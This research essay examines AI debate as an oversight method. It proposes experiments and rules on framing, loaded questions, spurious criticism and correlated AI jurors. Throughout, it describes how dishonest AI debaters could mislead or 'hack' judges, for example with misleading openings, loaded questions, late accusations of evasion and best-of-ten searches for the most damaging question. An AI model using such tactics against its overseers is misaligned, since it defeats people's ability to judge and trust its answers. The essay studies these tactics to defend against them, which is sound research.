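The detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues used a version of this. Each side began by describing the case with facts that favored its own suspect, without yet accusing anyone. These opening descriptions didn't remove the apparent advantage of speaking first. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when the other side did. They also chose the side with the manipulative speeches more often when it spoke first (67%) than when it spoke second (50%).

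But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The real culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If the first pair was easier, accuracy would differ between the pairs even if order had no effect. To separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories, researchers would need to run every story in both orders.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) found no significant difference between debates where both sides spoke simultaneously and those where they took turns. The study used 100 grade-school mathematics questions and a single AI judge, so the debaters had little opportunity to offer competing frames.

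It is probably safest to place the two openings side by side, or to show each order to half the judges. The openings should also explain why the proposed comparison answers the question. Otherwise the judge may prefer a column that compares 1.9% with 4.1% over one that lists four death rates, because it is easier to read.

A dishonest debater can use its opening to attack the other frame before the judge has understood it, for example by saying, "My opponent will blame Southside's deaths on its patients." That makes a good explanation sound like an excuse. Giving each side a short reply to the other's opening would help, but a word limit on openings wouldn't prevent this kind of attack.

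### Rules from competitive debating

Competitive debaters have spent decades trying to win under fixed rules. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former high school debater, proposes borrowing from American policy debate, in which two teams of two argue for about 90 minutes. Each speaker gives a constructive speech of eight or nine minutes to build the team's case, followed by three minutes of cross-examination, and later gives a rebuttal of five or six minutes. The speakers may also argue about what standard the judge should use.

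Rebuttals may not contain new arguments, and the speaking order flips so the team defending the proposition speaks first and last. Together, these rules make it harder to win by saving the best attack until nobody can reply, as critics learned to do in the training runs by Wells and colleagues. A ban on new arguments would also stop a dishonest debater from waiting until the final turn to accuse the honest side of dodging.

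The ban could hurt an honest debater who recognises a misleading frame late. If the Northside debater mentions the overall death rates only in its last constructive speech, the honest side needs to be able to introduce the missing figures afterwards. Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who now works on AI debate, suggests an exception in the comments, under which debaters would have to make each argument in their first speech or in direct response to something new. They could still disagree over what counts as new, and a dishonest debater could try to get the honest side's correction struck out.

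Elasky also points out that requiring a full opening case conflicts with the theory behind debate. The 2018 proposal is powerful because the debaters explore one path through a tree of arguments too large to write down. If each side must write out its whole case at the start, debate can solve only problems in the class MA, roughly those for which a checker can verify a single written proof with high confidence. A sensible compromise would be to require an opening breakdown but let debaters supply the details when the debate reaches them.

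These competitions also show how debate can go wrong. Elasky reports that in policy debate and one-against-one Lincoln-Douglas debate, the announced topic "often isn't even debated" because debaters have found other ways to win. David Africa, a former champion in parliamentary formats, describes debaters misusing phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward those phrases. Policy debaters read aloud at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments.

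A debate in which nobody argues the topic is an extreme case of framing control. These accounts are recollections, not measurements, and the competitions have no correct answers that would expose a team for changing the subject. Debaters and judges may also enjoy the unusual arguments. Still, people found these tactics while competing for trophies, and AI debaters in training will have far more rounds in which to find them. Adding rules may not help much if debaters then argue about the rules, as policy debaters already do when they dispute whether an argument is on topic. Africa adds that special roles make a debate harder to analyse mathematically and may weaken the benefits of training a model against itself.

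### Fines for spurious criticism

A penalty could discourage critics from condemning correct solutions or accusing honest debaters of evasion. To apply it, a referee would have to recognise false criticism, which AI models are bad at. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, tested how well 14 models check feedback. They recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback.

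Even a referee like this could deter some false criticism if the fine were large enough. Suppose a spurious objection gains the critic one point unless the referee catches it, in which case the critic forfeits the point and is fined. If the referee catches 25% of spurious objections, making them loses points on average once the fine exceeds three points (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3 at break-even). If the referee also wrongly flags 4% of valid objections, an honest critic loses the point and the three-point fine each time, an average of about 0.16 points per objection (0.04 × 4).

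A more suspicious referee isn't necessarily better. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback. With it as the referee, the necessary fine would fall to about 0.9 points, but an honest critic would lose about 0.30 points per objection. Training would also favor false objections that the referee misses, so the 25% catch rate would fall over time and the fine would have to keep rising.

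Another approach is to reward critics for admitting that a solution is correct. Elasky notes that conceding makes no sense for a critic without some reward. But if a win earns one point and a concession earns 0.3, a critic gains by conceding whenever its chance of winning is below 30%. Its chance may be that low because the solution is correct, or because the solution contains an error that the judge wouldn't understand. The reward would therefore discourage bluffing, but also discourage honest critics from explaining difficult errors.

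### Teaching judges to recognise a legitimate refusal

An AI judge could learn the difference between refusal and evasion from labelled examples. But it might learn what legitimate refusals look like instead of learning to check the premise. If every good refusal in the training data contains a figure and a reason, a dishonest debater could pass off an evasion as a legitimate refusal by including both.

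Paired examples would make this shortcut useless. In one version of the hospital case, the records show that equally ill patients do better at Southside, and in the other, they do better at Northside. Both versions have the same question and the same reply, "Southside doesn't lose patients whom Northside would have saved." The reply is honest in the first version and false in the second, so a judge who looks only at its wording will be right half the time. During training, the judge would need to see the records or a debate that brings out the relevant figures, and would learn to look for those figures.

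Judges may also need to keep learning as the debaters change, to protect against tactics that work only on an outdated judge. But in the image experiments of *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, updating the judge in this way removed debate's advantage over consultancy, so better judges may reduce the need for an opponent. Nobody knows whether the same would happen with arguments.

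Training human judges to spot manipulation might help too. Only 30% of the people in the detective-story experiment correctly identified which side was using a manipulative style. They chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. But participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

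Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing checklists that legal scholars have proposed for courts. Before choosing a winner, the judge would assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments. People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. However, more careful judges might also be more likely to mention it.

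The checklist's wording matters for loaded questions. Asking "Did the debater answer?" would increase the evasion penalty, while asking "Is what the question assumes true, and how do you know?" directs the judge to the missing information. A dishonest debater who knew the checklist would supply material for every item, so researchers should test it on debaters who have practised against it. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda treats systematic errors by human supervisors as an unsolved problem.

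### Can a jury catch what one judge misses?

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they argue that diverse juries might reduce this risk. Voudouris also proposed this in his talk, but said the jurors' errors must be relatively uncorrelated because voting amplifies any bias they share.

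AI jurors' errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they err on exactly the same items.

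If k jurors have an average error correlation of φ, their votes contain about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. For Kohli's nine models, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Applying the formula to repeated votes from a single model, with correlations from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, gives even lower figures:

| Jury of nine | Error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
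| --- | --- | --- |
| Models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| The same models, reasoning in writing first | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| Copies of one MiniMax model | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Copies of one Qwen3 model | 0.94 to 0.97 | About 1 |

Adding jurors barely helps, because with a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes. Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either, since the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies. All nine models agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. On a second set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, less often than the best single model, which was right 84.2% of the time.

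Human jurors appear to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on these tasks, although the estimate treats people as interchangeable. Nobody had tried to mislead these people, and a misleading frame could make their errors much more alike.

Letting AI jurors talk to each other can also make them less accurate. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues gave panels of AI jurors correct or mistaken beliefs about a topic before a debate. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. In panels of seven copies that didn't need to agree, jurors in the minority gave up a correct belief more often (16.5%) than a mistaken one (8.6%).

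Discussion worked better in panels of seven made up of different models, where accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Jurors in the minority now gave up mistaken beliefs more often than correct ones. The jurors on these panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in these panels.

If debaters exploit only some of the jurors, it matters how the jurors' opinions are combined. *RoPoLL* proves that a single corrupted AI judge can shift a panel's average score without limit, whereas a more robust way of averaging tolerates corruption in up to half the panel. One juror can do less damage when the votes are yes-or-no. But neither method helps when the same frame misleads most of the jury.

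Researchers could at least make a shared weakness harder for debaters to find by keeping some jurors out of training. If the debaters win more often before the jurors used in training but not before the held-out jurors, they have probably learned to exploit the training jurors. This comparison would miss any weakness that both groups share, so some of the held-out jurors should be people.

### An experiment on loaded questions

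To measure the evasion penalty, researchers could show people debates that are identical except for one question and its reply. The question is fair or loaded, and the honest debater answers directly, refuses with a reason or dodges. The hospital case would have six versions:

| Reply | Fair: "Why do more patients die at Southside?" | Loaded: "Why does Southside lose patients whom Northside would have saved?" |
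| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | "Because most of its patients are high-risk." | "Because its equipment is older." |
| Reasoned refusal | "I won't compare totals, because the patients differ." | "It doesn't. Patients of either kind die less often here." |
| Dodge | "Southside's surgeons are very experienced." | "Southside's surgeons are very experienced." |

The fair question counts as fair because 41 patients died at Southside and 19 at Northside. Each participant would judge only one version, so nobody could notice what differed between versions. A seventh group would read the debate without the exchange, to show whether the honest debater loses support by refusing to answer or gains it by answering directly.

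The most important comparison is between a direct answer and a reasoned refusal when the question is loaded. If judges choose the right hospital more often after a direct answer that makes the false admission than after a refusal, training on their verdicts would teach honest debaters to accept false premises. It also matters whether judges penalize refusals less when the question is loaded than when it is fair. If the penalty is no smaller for loaded questions, judges are punishing refusals without considering whether they are justified.

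The researchers should repeat the fair-question versions with the dishonest debater replying. A penalty for dodging helps the judge in those cases, and the researchers need to measure both that benefit and the penalty's harm to tell which is greater.

Judges would choose a hospital and give the probability that they are right. After the verdict, they would rate both debaters' honesty and say whether the question assumed anything false. Asking earlier might alert them to the trick. The probabilities also allow the researchers to calculate the agent score difference, a measure proposed by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues:

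log(probability the judge gives the true answer when a debater argues for it) − log(probability the judge gives the false answer when a debater argues for that).

In a debate with both sides present, a judge who gives Southside an 80% chance produces a difference of ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or 1.39. At 60%, the difference is 0.41. This measure shows how much a debater gains by being honest, which accuracy alone can hide. If a judge believed everything AI systems said, the judge would be accurate as long as the systems happened to be truthful, but the systems would have no reason to remain so.

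### How many judgments are enough?

Detecting a fall in correct verdicts from 70% to 60% takes about 356 judgments per condition for an 80% chance of finding the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a penalty for refusing to answer that is 10 points larger after a fair question than after a loaded one takes about 700 per condition, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of four groups instead of two.

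These numbers assume that the judgments are independent. If ten people judge each debate and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.05, the number of judgments needed rises from 356 to about 516 (356 × 1.45). It is therefore better to use many debates with a few judges each than to have hundreds of people read about the same two hospitals. Using many topics also prevents one unusually obvious false premise from deciding the result.

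Experiments of this size are affordable. Liu and colleagues paid participants $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. At those rates, 700 people in each of the six main conditions would cost at most $21,000. The group without the exchange and the versions with a dishonest respondent, with 356 people in each, would add about $7,000. Recruitment fees and repeated judgments of the same debate would raise the total.

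The researchers also need to match the replies for length, confidence and number of figures. Otherwise a reasoned refusal might win because it contains more information, or lose because it is harder to read. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment should check that each dodge looks like a dodge, and subject experts should check every premise. The opponent's next speech should be the same in every version. A follow-up could then add one sentence accusing the honest debater of avoiding the question, to measure the accusation's effect.

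### An experiment on who sets the frame

A separate experiment would keep the facts the same and change only the opening:

| Who opens | How |
| --- | --- |
| Dishonest debater | With the misleading breakdown |
| Honest debater | With the accurate breakdown |
| Both | Each with its own breakdown, in random order |
| Dishonest debater | With a neutral summary of the facts |

By the end, every transcript would contain the same figures, so any difference in verdicts would come from how and when the judge received them. Comparing the misleading opening with the neutral one would separate the effect of the frame from the effect of speaking first, and comparing the misleading opening with the paired openings would test the remedy. With 356 judgments for each opening, the experiment would need 1,424 in total.

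The topics must include some where the overall figures are the right comparison. Otherwise, a judge could do well on the hospital case just by always preferring group figures. For example, if a debater divides patients by whether they had complications after surgery, the comparison may hide the harm a bad surgeon does by causing complications. A judge should reject that breakdown even though it is more detailed.

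After the debate, the researchers could ask judges which comparison they had used and why. The answers would distinguish judges who accepted the misleading frame from those who rejected it but made a mistake with the numbers. They would also identify judges who chose the right hospital for an irrelevant reason, whose verdicts would be weak evidence that the honest frame had worked.

### Testing the remedies on debaters who adapt

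Once researchers have measured the basic effects, they can add one rule at a time and see whether the evasion penalty or the effect of the opening shrinks. An experiment on a rule that protects honest refusals should also include dishonest challenges to fair questions, because otherwise a judge who upholds every challenge would appear to perform very well.

Debates written in advance can't show how debaters would adapt to a rule. An intermediate test that needs less compute than training is to pick the best of several attempts. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that ten attempts are enough to reveal judge hacking in some cases. In the hospital debate, the dishonest side could write ten loaded questions and keep the one whose refusal hurts the honest side most. If a new rule works against the first attempt but fails against the best of ten, it probably isn't ready for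 a training run.

These tests need a sufficiently capable judge. Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability, so a rule that would work with a better judge could fail with a very weak one. Researchers should also keep the judge's full replies. In the debates reported in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for option A, and nobody could later tell how much of the improvement between rounds came from fixing these errors.

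A full training run would then show whether honest debaters keep refusing loaded questions. At regular intervals, the researchers would give the debaters the same set of fair and loaded questions, whose premises the experts had checked, and count how often they refused each kind. Fewer refusals of fair questions would be an improvement. But if refusals of loaded questions also fell, the judge would be training the debaters to accept false premises, even if overall accuracy were still rising.
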